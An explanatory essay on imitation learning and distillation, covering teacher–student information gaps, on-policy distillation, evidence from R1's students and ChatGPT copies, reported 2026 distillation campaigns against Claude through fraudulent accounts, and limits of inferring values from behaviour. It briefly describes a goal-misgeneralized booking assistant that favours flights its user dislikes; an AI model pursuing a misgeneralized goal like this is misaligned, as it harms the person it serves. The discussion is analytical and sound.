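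The game also takes a lot of work. Hugh has to understand what Eva is looking for, and may need help from AI assistants to imitate a machine convincingly. Eva must tell success from failure, and the game is likely to fail if she is much stronger or weaker than Arthur. Researchers already play an informal version of the game when they choose tasks, and ways of doing them, that their systems can copy.

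### Teachers trained to be imitable

When the teacher is itself an AI system, developers can train it to behave in ways that the student can copy. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train both together and subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward at every step:

reward − KL(teacher‖student)

With this penalty, the teacher does better if it keeps to situations where the student would act the same way. In a test maze, a shortcut runs through lava, and the student can't tell the safe cells from the lava. An ordinary teacher takes the shortcut, and students trained to copy it by behaviour cloning or DAgger fail. The penalised teacher walks around the maze instead, and its student follows without difficulty. In another test, a teacher that flies a drone using exact measurements learns to point the camera forward, though only its student needs the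 camera.

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) restricts what the teacher can know instead of penalising what it does. One network summarises what the teacher sees, another summarises what the student sees, and training makes their summaries of the same moment agree. The teacher has to act on its summary alone, so in theory it can't use information the student lacks. In a task called Corners, an agent must reach one corner of a grid, and only the teacher can see which. After training, the researchers tried to identify the correct corner from the teacher's summary and succeeded 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

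They compared students on several tasks. In TunnelVision, the student sees only the three cells in front of it, while the teacher sees every neighbouring cell. CollectHealth gives the agents much more detailed observations. The figures are the students' success rates:

| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
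| Penalised teacher | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| Shared summary | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Rewards only, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

The ordinary teachers behind the first two rows succeeded every time. In Corners and TunnelVision, students that copied these teachers did far worse than students with no teacher. DAgger helped a lot in CollectHealth, but in the other two tasks it mostly collected more answers that the student couldn't use, because they came from the same over-informed teacher. When the researchers let the students see what the teacher saw, all the methods came close to the teacher's performance. This is good evidence that missing information caused the failures.

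The penalty made the teachers slightly worse, with success rates of 93% to 95%. In a fourth task, which involved making a simulated animal run, the penalised teacher got less than half the reward of an ordinary one. Teachers with the shared summary performed almost as well as ordinary teachers. But this method needs matched observations from the teacher and the student, and it doesn't guarantee that the student can copy the resulting behaviour. The researchers ran all of these tests in simulation, with teachers they had trained themselves from a known reward. Nobody can retrain a human expert or another company's model in this way. And if people had reasons to trust the original teacher's values, they would have to check those values again after the extra training.

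Sometimes hiding information from the teacher is enough. *Racing the Clock* uses an expert that plans its route from room to room without knowing what the unexplored rooms contain. The expert's choices then depend only on what a student could discover by exploring or learn from other buildings.

Choudhury and Sodhi tried something similar with language models, using a version of DAgger. The student, a small Llama model, played text games about household chores. The teacher, GPT-4o, knew where everything was and corrected the student's reasoning and actions, but was told not to reveal this hidden information. The student's success rate was 73.1% when the corrections used very little of the information, 91% when they used a moderate amount, and 5.22% when they used the most. If the student is looking for a mug and the teacher says "go to shelf 3", the student solves that game but learns to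 go to shelf 3 in games where the mug is somewhere else. It learns how to search if the teacher says instead that mugs are often on shelves.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to every token a language model writes:

1. The student writes a response y to a prompt x.
2. At each position t, the teacher reads the prompt and the student's text so far, and gives its probabilities pₜ for the next token. The student's own probabilities are qₜ.
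3. The developer computes the distance between them, usually the reverse KL, by adding up over every token v in the vocabulary: Dₜ = Σᵥ qₜ(v) log( qₜ(v) / pₜ(v) ).
4. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the average of Dₜ smaller. The teacher doesn't change.
5. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

Suppose the student writes that 7 × 8 = 54. It had given "54" a probability of 0.6 and "56" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99. Dₜ is then about 2.1, compared with nearly 0 at positions where the two agree. The teacher then scores the rest of the response with the mistake in it, and may give a high probability to words that begin a correction. This can teach the student to recover from its own errors. The teacher's transcripts would rarely show such a recovery, because the teacher rarely makes this mistake.

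DAgger keeps all its old data, and the teacher usually provides one action per situation. On-policy distillation normally uses text the student has just written, and the teacher provides a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities give the student far more information than a single action would, and developers report good benchmark results. But the developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide in full. The student also has to write every training example, which is slow, and the teacher has to process all of them. The teacher's probabilities may also be unreliable when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write.

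The method doesn't remove an imitation gap either. When Cursor trains a model to match a copy of itself that has seen a hint, the copy may favour words that make sense only to someone who has read the hint. What the student learns from this depends on the direction of the KL divergence. With forward KL, it learns the ordinary average of the teacher's probabilities across situations that look the same to the student, as in Poisoned Doors. With reverse KL, the optimal student gives each action a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's, which is very low if the teacher gives that action a very low probability in even some of those situations.

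An invented version of Poisoned Doors shows how much this can matter. There are four doors, and everyone knows the code to the first, which is safe. The teacher opens the best door with probability 0.99, the safe door with probability 0.01, and each of the two poisoned doors with probability one in a million. A student trained with forward KL opens the safe door 1% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, while a student trained with reverse KL opens the safe door 97% of the time. The reverse KL student avoids doors that the teacher would sometimes strongly reject, much as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious student avoids anything that a plausible model of its teacher rules out.

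In the same way, a student that doesn't know a date might learn to say so instead of inventing one, provided that the teacher always gives "I don't know" a much higher probability than it gives a wrong date. The student's behavior would then depend on very small probabilities that have almost no effect on what the teacher itself writes. If the teacher gave "I don't know" as little probability as a wrong date, the student would go back to guessing.

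## How much skill has been passed on in practice

In early 2023, several groups trained open language models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that these models nearly matched it. The developers of one model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained their own copies and concluded that they had learned ChatGPT's style but very little of its ability. If that were true of imitation in general, a student would gain little from a better teacher.

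### Copies of ChatGPT

Gudibande and colleagues trained three base models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on amounts of ChatGPT output ranging from 300,000 to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the trained models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the trained models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

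Tests with definite answers gave a very different result. One of them was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| What the student learned from | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT output | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's conversations on all subjects | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on general conversation made both students less accurate, and adding more of it didn't help. It didn't improve their scores for coding or general knowledge either. Training on short factual questions worked much better, closing 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger student and ChatGPT.

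The students' style came to resemble ChatGPT's closely. On prompts that ChatGPT had answered with a list, the original LLaMA model wrote a list 13% of the time, the student with the most training 81%, and ChatGPT itself, asked again, 83%. When the researchers asked their best student why one learning algorithm improves on another, it gave a tidy, confident list of differences that were all wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

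The researchers' explanation was that a modest amount of extra training teaches a model to use knowledge it already has but adds very little new knowledge. They warned that copying a better-informed model may even teach a student to guess. An imitation gap would also produce this kind of bluffing. They thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a dataset much closer in size to the one used for pretraining, and that developers would do better to build stronger base models.

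ChatGPT may have seen the test questions during training, as the researchers acknowledge, which would exaggerate the gap. But the 7-point gain may overstate what the student learned, because the test required an exact match and the student may partly have learned to answer in a few words. The study is good evidence that a small, general sample of a teacher's conversation passes on manner much faster than knowledge. It doesn't show that imitation can't pass on ability, since a narrower experiment in the same study partly succeeded.

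### A chess player that doesn't look ahead

Style and ability are easy to tell apart in chess, because a confident tone doesn't win games. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to copy Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days.

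The students were transformers, the kind of network that language models use, and they learned to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, a student predicted the chance of winning after each legal move and picked the move with the highest chance, without searching ahead.

The largest student had 270 million parameters and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in its training data. It can't have achieved these results by memorising positions, because almost every game of chess soon reaches positions that nobody has recorded.

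The student was still weaker than its teacher. In the researchers' own tournament, it was rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2711 with the same thinking time it had used as the teacher. By the usual formula, the student would score about 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish. Doubling the student's size from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 rating points, and Ruoss and colleagues suspect that closing the gap might take a different design rather than a bigger network.

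A smaller student learned by ordinary behaviour cloning, copying only the move Stockfish preferred. It solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for a student of the same size that learned Stockfish's estimate for every move. Most of this difference seems to come from the amount of data, since one position gives about 30 estimates but only one best move.

The grandmaster rating probably overstates the student's skill. Its rating against computer opponents on Lichess was lower, at 2299, perhaps partly because people resign lost games while programs play on. The student was bad at finishing games it had almost won, because many moves looked equally good and it switched between plans. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the student's top five all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, so the teacher helped finish some games. Even so, the student learned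 a great deal of chess by imitation alone. It had about as many examples as its designers could have wanted, unlike anyone copying ChatGPT from shared conversations.

### What R1's students learned

The strongest evidence from language models came in January 2025. DeepSeek's six Qwen and Llama students learned from 800,000 samples of R1's output, by supervised learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives their scores on AIME 2024 (an American mathematics competition for schools), MATH-500 (easier mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The figures are percentages:

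| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

*DAPO* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, reports that the 32-billion-parameter student's base model could solve almost none of the AIME problems before further training. The student therefore closed about nine-tenths of the gap to R1 on that test. The smallest student, which is small enough for a phone, easily beat GPT-4o, one of the best commercial systems of the previous year, at mathematics but was far behind it in science and programming. Its mathematics results alone would therefore overstate its general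 ability.

Several things had changed since the copies of ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the two results which change mattered most. R1's transcripts include the reasoning as well as the answer. There was also much more data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. The students were newer and better models to begin with. Competition mathematics also depends more on method than on recalling facts, which small models do badly.

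The amount of data may matter less than it seems. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) uses R1's answers to just 920 old AIME problems as training data, including the roughly 15% that R1 got wrong. A student is unlikely to learn much new mathematics from 920 worked solutions, but it could learn to try a second approach when the first fails and to check its result before answering. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that extra training mostly draws out what a model already knows. But it also makes their distinction between style and substance less clear, because a habit of checking one's work is a large part of being good at mathematics.

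### The same model with rewards and no teacher

DeepSeek also tested whether the 32-billion-parameter model could have reached the same level without copying R1. It trained the same base model for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. This version scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the student that had copied R1. It also scored lower on the other three tests, by 17 points in programming and about 3 points on MATH-500.

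The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, explains part of the difference. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, typically 16, and a program checks them. Leaving aside a reward for correct formatting, answer i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its *advantage* is then:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

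Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will get all 16 answers wrong 85% of the time. A teacher's transcript, however, gives the student something to learn at every token, even when the student could never have found the solution.

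Copying a stronger model helps small models the most. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, a math competition. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to copy DeepSeek's R1 scored 55.5% on it.

One weakness of the comparison is that the result of reinforcement learning depends heavily on how well the developers tune it. *DAPO* describes a better-tuned version that brought the same 32-billion-parameter base model to 50% on AIME in half as many steps as DeepSeek had used, while an untuned version reached only 30%. The student that copied R1 is still well ahead of all three reinforcement learning runs, but the size of its lead can change by 20 points depending on the tuning.

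The model without a teacher may also have learned from one indirectly. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on ordinary web pages and books, and found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Other companies' base models may have been trained on similar text. As a check, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model existed. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions. So a model can learn to reason from rewards without having read any reasoning model's transcripts, though this one still scored far below R1's students.

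The comparison also omits the cost of training the teacher. R1 acquired its own skill mainly through reinforcement learning on a very large model. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical way to improve small models, but that going beyond the existing level may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek expected further training with reinforcement learning to improve its students substantially, but the early attempts were disappointing. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested models that other groups had built from the 1.5-billion-parameter student. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15%, which the retest didn't confirm. Two other models did better on AIME 2024, but most of their advantage disappeared on AIME 2025, which suggests that their developers had tuned them to the older test. Only DeepscaleR was clearly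 better across the tests. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem changes a score by more than 3 points, and many of the differences reported in 2025 were probably noise.

### What on-policy distillation costs

R1's students learned from finished transcripts, but developers have since turned increasingly to on-policy distillation. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models this way and reported better results than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the computing time. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used the method to match a reinforcement learning baseline with a fraction of the computation.

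On-policy distillation is more efficient because the teacher scores every token, so the student learns more from each answer. A reward for a right or wrong result carries at most one bit of information about an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, and it doesn't show which steps earned the reward.

The same method can recover skills that a model has lost. The developers of GLM-5, a Chinese model, found that later rounds of reinforcement learning had damaged skills learned in earlier ones, so they used an earlier version of the model as the teacher to restore them. Thinking Machines did something similar with a model that had forgotten part of its earlier training while learning a new subject.

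The developers reported these figures themselves and left out the cost of training the teacher. A lab that merges ten specialists into one student has already paid for ten runs of reinforcement learning. A tenth of the cost is therefore a fair estimate for moving a skill into a small model once a larger one has it, but not for creating the skill.

### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

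In 2026 these measurements became part of a political argument. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused three Chinese companies of extracting abilities from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming agents, use of tools |
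| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, programming, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which would produce transcripts like R1's. Anthropic claimed that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and warned that the copies would probably lack Claude's safeguards.

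The count measures how much the companies took, but not how much their models learned from it. Some of what they took wasn't for imitation. DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and companies also extract large numbers of new problems for their own models to practise on. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of the effect, since it competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips.

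Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, tried to estimate the effect of distillation in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. If each exchange was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's dataset for supervised training after pretraining was about 20 billion tokens, so this much text could make a real difference. DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. Lambert thought Anthropic's concern was fair, but he didn't consider distillation crucial to the Chinese models' abilities.

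The total depends directly on the length of an exchange, which is a guess. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suggests that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or fewer than 8,000 per exchange. Neither figure includes text from accounts that Anthropic didn't find or from other American models.

Epoch AI approached the matter from a different direction in April. It asked whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power, which was roughly the position of several Chinese companies. Its evidence was mixed:

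- R1's students seem to have saved several times the pretraining computation on GPQA, and hundreds of times or more on MATH.
- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit for what distillation contributed.
- OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially of factual knowledge.

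Epoch AI guessed that distillation lets a lab use several times less computation, but probably not ten times less, and that the savings are much larger for a lab that wants only one narrow skill. It describes its evidence as patchy. The three cases measure different things (computation, training data and model size), and it isn't clear how to convert one into another. Popular tests also make distillation look better than it is, because developers can choose transcripts that suit the tests.

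In June, a third commentator, a researcher whose own company trains on other models' output, said he thought people had greatly exaggerated the effect. In his account, companies use a rival's transcripts mostly to give their model a good start, then get the big improvements from reinforcement learning. If they lost access to American models, they could pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do, or train on the best of their own model's attempts. He pointed out that DeepSeek had already shown this was possible. R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME through reinforcement learning alone.

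### Why analysts credit reinforcement learning

All three assessments give reinforcement learning an important part in the newest models, mainly because a model learns this way by comparing its own attempts, and a company can't substitute Claude's. Generating these attempts takes most of the computation, as Lambert explains in Interconnects, and a company has to do it on its own chips. It also has to build the practice problems and the programs that check the answers. Agents need reinforcement learning most, because they have to recover from their own mistakes over long tasks.

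But we can't use this argument to work out how much of a model's final ability came from its teacher, because imitation and reinforcement learning depend on each other. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 1% of the time, and training on a few thousand of Claude's transcripts raises this to 10%. The gain is only 9 points, but if the model makes 16 attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning, the share of problems on which every attempt fails, and from which it therefore learns nothing, drops from 85% to 19%. Reinforcement learning might then raise the model's score to 70%. An analyst would credit reinforcement learning with 60 of the 69 points gained, although it would have been far slower without the transcripts.

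How much imitation contributes also depends on the model's size. For R1's small students, nearly all the improvement came from imitation, and most early attempts to add reinforcement learning achieved little. A company trying to match the best models has no teacher much stronger than its own model to copy, so it has to rely more on its own reinforcement learning. Training the same large model with and without Claude's transcripts, followed by the same reinforcement learning, would settle the dispute. None of these estimates is based on such a comparison.

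### When a better teacher makes the student worse

Lambert also mentions that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. In 2026, a group of AI safety researchers investigated this by training Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' answers to ordinary chat requests, then giving them 200 problems from each of four tests. The students mostly kept their ability to follow instructions and answer multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that need long reasoning.

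Some students lost ability partly because they were copying weaker models, but Qwen students also lost ability after learning from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Removing the few simple mathematics problems from the chat requests made no difference.

The researchers concluded that the students had switched to an unfamiliar way of reasoning. A Qwen model normally lays out its mathematics with headings and formal notation, and its reinforcement learning taught it to solve problems in that form. After training on a small Llama model's chat, it stopped doing this and reasoned in a style it had never practised. Several results support this explanation:

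- Training the student briefly on its own earlier answers to unrelated chat requests usually restored most of its ability.
- Starting the student's solution with some text from its original version also helped.
- Students that learned to continue a teacher's lists of three-digit numbers, which contain no reasoning, lost much less.
- Models with a separate reasoning mode kept their ability when the researchers trained only their final answers.

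So the student still had most of the skill it seemed to have lost, but had stopped using it. But a Qwen student given 64 attempts at each problem narrowed the gap to its original version without closing it, and one large Llama model recovered only partly after the researchers had retrained all of its parameters.

This was one informal set of experiments with 200 problems per test, so a single score could be off by about 7 points either way, although the largest losses were bigger than that. The results still help explain why the same method gave such different results with R1. R1's transcripts showed a style of reasoning applied to hard mathematics, and the students learned to use it there. Short chat answers show a teacher's tone but almost none of its problem-solving, so a student trained on them can lose its own way of solving problems without learning a new one. The drop in factual accuracy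 that Gudibande and colleagues saw after training on general conversation may have been an early case of this. On-policy distillation should reduce the problem, because the student trains on text it wrote itself.

### Students that surpass their teachers

A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 repeated the accusation against Chinese companies. It stated that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they seem comparable on selected tests and cost far less to make. Lebovic (2026) quoted the memorandum and disagreed the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*.

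Lebovic's main example was GLM 5.1, a successor to GLM-5 that its developers had allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6. It beat Opus 4.6 on a private test with ten scenarios in which a model has to find and exploit real security flaws. Lebovic's team had discovered the flaws earlier, including one at a major American bank, and they weren't public, so a developer couldn't have prepared a model for them. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also beat Opus 4.6, and a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop in compressed form did so in some scenarios. The newest American models of the time, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still did better than GLM 5.1.

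It's unclear whether this is a case of a student surpassing its teacher. Anthropic's February post named three companies, but not the developers of GLM or Qwen. If GLM 5.1 did learn from Claude, it probably also learned a lot from its own reinforcement learning, and testing the finished model can't show how much came from each. The test had only ten scenarios, and it doesn't separate skill from willingness, because a model that refused to break into a bank's website would get the same score as one that didn't know how. Lebovic accepts that the test doesn't cover everything the models can do, so the memorandum could be right about overall performance and wrong about computer security.

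At one time Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was better than its largest, Claude Opus. In Interconnects, Lambert attributes much of this to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus, though he is recalling another company's practice from outside. Those unreleased versions may have been better than the public Opus, so Sonnet may not have surpassed the model it learned from.

A student can surpass its teacher if its developers train it on something better than the teacher's typical attempt. They can discard the teacher's mistakes. R1 answered 85.4% of the 920 old AIME problems correctly, and a student trained only on those correct answers would have a better example to follow than R1's average attempt. They can also combine several attempts. R1 scores 79.8% on AIME 2024 with one answer per problem and 86.7% when it answers many times and the most common answer counts, so a student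 that learned to give that answer on the first try would beat R1's single attempts. This is a form of amplification that uses extra copies of the teacher instead of a person with assistants. A student with ten specialist teachers can also be a better all-round model than any of them.

Each of these methods relies on something the teacher already does some of the time. Even with 64 attempts per problem, R1 solved only 90% of AIME 2024, so there was no correct transcript to select for the rest. Ruoss and colleagues expected that a network trained on a strong chess program's evaluations wouldn't play much better than the program. To go well beyond the teacher, a student needs another source of improvement, such as the search that AlphaGo Zero ran on top of its network, or rewards for solving problems that its teacher couldn't.

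## Why behaviour alone does not settle what the teacher values

An evaluator can find out how much of a teacher's skill a student has acquired by marking its answers. Values are harder to check, because agents that want quite different things can behave in exactly the same way. Suppose an agent always takes an apple when it could have had a pear. There are at least three explanations:

| Explanation | What it wants | How it chooses | What a friend should bring |
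|---|---|---|---|
| It likes apples | Apples | Well | An apple |
| It likes pears | Pears | As badly as possible | A pear |
| It has a habit | Neither | Takes the apple regardless | Either |

Watching the agent take another thousand apples wouldn't show which explanation is right, since all three predict the same behaviour. The second explanation sounds silly only because we already know a lot about how people choose. An observer with nothing but the recordings would have no reason to reject it.

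### From behaviour back to rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. These always include a reward of zero for everything, since every policy then does equally well. To exclude such answers, Ng and Russell looked for a reward that made the agent's choices better than the alternatives by a wide margin. They also favoured rewards that are zero in most situations. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they accepted that other rules of thumb might be useful too.

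Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had already found a large family of rewards that lead to the same best policy, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Then add this to the reward for each move from s to the next situation, s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, because each move subtracts the potential that the previous move added. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting situation. The agent can't change where it started, so the best policy stays the same. Adding F is called *potential-based reward shaping*.

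For example, a woman walks from home over a bridge to a market. She gets a reward of 20 for reaching the market and nothing for anything else, and γ is 0.9. If the bridge is given a potential of 10 and everywhere else a potential of 0, the new reward gives her 9 for stepping onto the bridge and 10 for going on to the market. Her discounted total from home is 18 under either reward. She gains nothing by walking back and forth, because turning back gives her −10, which after discounting cancels the 9 she got for stepping onto the bridge. So an observer can't tell from her walks whether she likes being on the bridge or only wants to reach the market.

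Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other addition to the reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result to the full set of reward changes that leave the best policies unchanged.

This ambiguity is often harmless, since someone using the wrong reward to plan the woman's route would still get the right route. It causes trouble if the observer attaches the extra reward to the wrong thing. In the recordings, she steps onto the bridge whenever she sets off down the road, so an observer might credit the 9 to the road. If a flood washed the bridge away, this observer would expect her to keep setting off towards a river she can't cross.

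### Why a simple explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't identify an agent's values by choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. They divide an agent into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's good sense, biases and mistakes. They suppose that the observer already knows the agent's policy π in every possible situation and only has to find a planner and a reward for which p(R) = π.

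For any policy at all, the three explanations of the apple-eater become:

- a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward
- a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the lowest
- a reward of 0 for everything, with a planner that produces π whatever the reward is

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no such description can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three descriptions above adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so all three are about as simple as possible. But none of them helps us understand a person. The first, for instance, treats every mistake people make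 as what they wanted.

A sensible account of someone's values would probably be longer, because it would have to describe their biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible account.

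The argument about opposite values doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the correct reward and have the planner reverse it back, the policy is unchanged and the program is barely longer. So for every plausible account of what someone wants, there is an about equally simple account in which they want the reverse. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

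The argument does depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stood for the correct account of human values, but they would need to know that account first.

An observer who can't rule out any possible reward can't be much help. With the apple-eater, the observer could choose between the two fruits by tossing a coin and would be wrong half the time. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem which implies that no plan can guarantee a much better result. Whatever the observer does, the loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

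### Ways to narrow the possibilities

The usual remedy is to assume that the agent is roughly rational. In the most common version, it chooses action a in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q is how good the action is for the agent and β measures how reliably it picks better actions. If β is positive, an agent that always takes apples can't prefer pears. If it takes apples nine times out of ten, then β times the difference in value between the fruits is ln 9, or about 2.2. But the same product could come from a strong preference and careless choices, or from a weak preference and careful ones.

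This assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If someone wants to give up smoking but lights a cigarette every evening, each cigarette makes the observer more confident that they want to smoke. Researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the bias and the preference together. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions behind such models *normative*, because no amount of observation can supply them. They don't consider the problem hopeless, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. People must therefore share some of these assumptions, and developers could try to find a minimal set.

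Observing the agent in more varied situations also helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. Alice dislikes stops, night flights and high prices, but the assistant has learned to avoid stops and to like night flights and high prices. In the table, Alice's score is −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for a night flight, while the assistant's is +1, −5 and +2. I made up the second choice to show what could happen next.

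| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice: Alice's pick | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: alternative | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: alternative | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: option A | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| New choice: option B | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Alice picked the only non-stop flight, so both sets of scores are consistent with her choice. When there are two non-stop flights, the scores lead to different bookings, and the assistant books the flight she would hate. A single past choice between two such flights could have revealed the error.

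If the agent always chooses optimally, an observer who saw it in every possible environment could identify its reward, apart from harmless changes of scale. But an agent with the opposite reward that always made the worst choice by its own standard would behave the same way in every environment. Varied data therefore can't replace the assumption that the agent is rational.

Several like-minded teachers can provide some of the same variety. A short shopper who takes apples may have been unable to reach the pears, but that explanation is less likely if a tall shopper with the same tastes also takes apples. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is about this kind of evidence. Such evidence can't reveal a mistake that all the teachers make, though, and the observer has to assume beforehand that the teachers share the same values.

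Another option is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling with a hand that only four tens could beat. She may want Bob's money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may love him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the tens. These opposite motives produce the same move. Someone who could read her decision procedure could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but they would first have to know which part of the procedure represented the cards. That is easy in a program with labelled variables and hard in a brain or a neural network.

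### When an imitator needs to know

Uncertainty about what the teacher values doesn't affect a student that does what the teacher would do in every situation. If the student takes an apple wherever the teacher would, it does as well as the teacher would, whether or not the teacher likes apples. This is an advantage over systems that infer a reward and pursue it, because a system that inferred the wrong reward might work towards the opposite of what the teacher wants.

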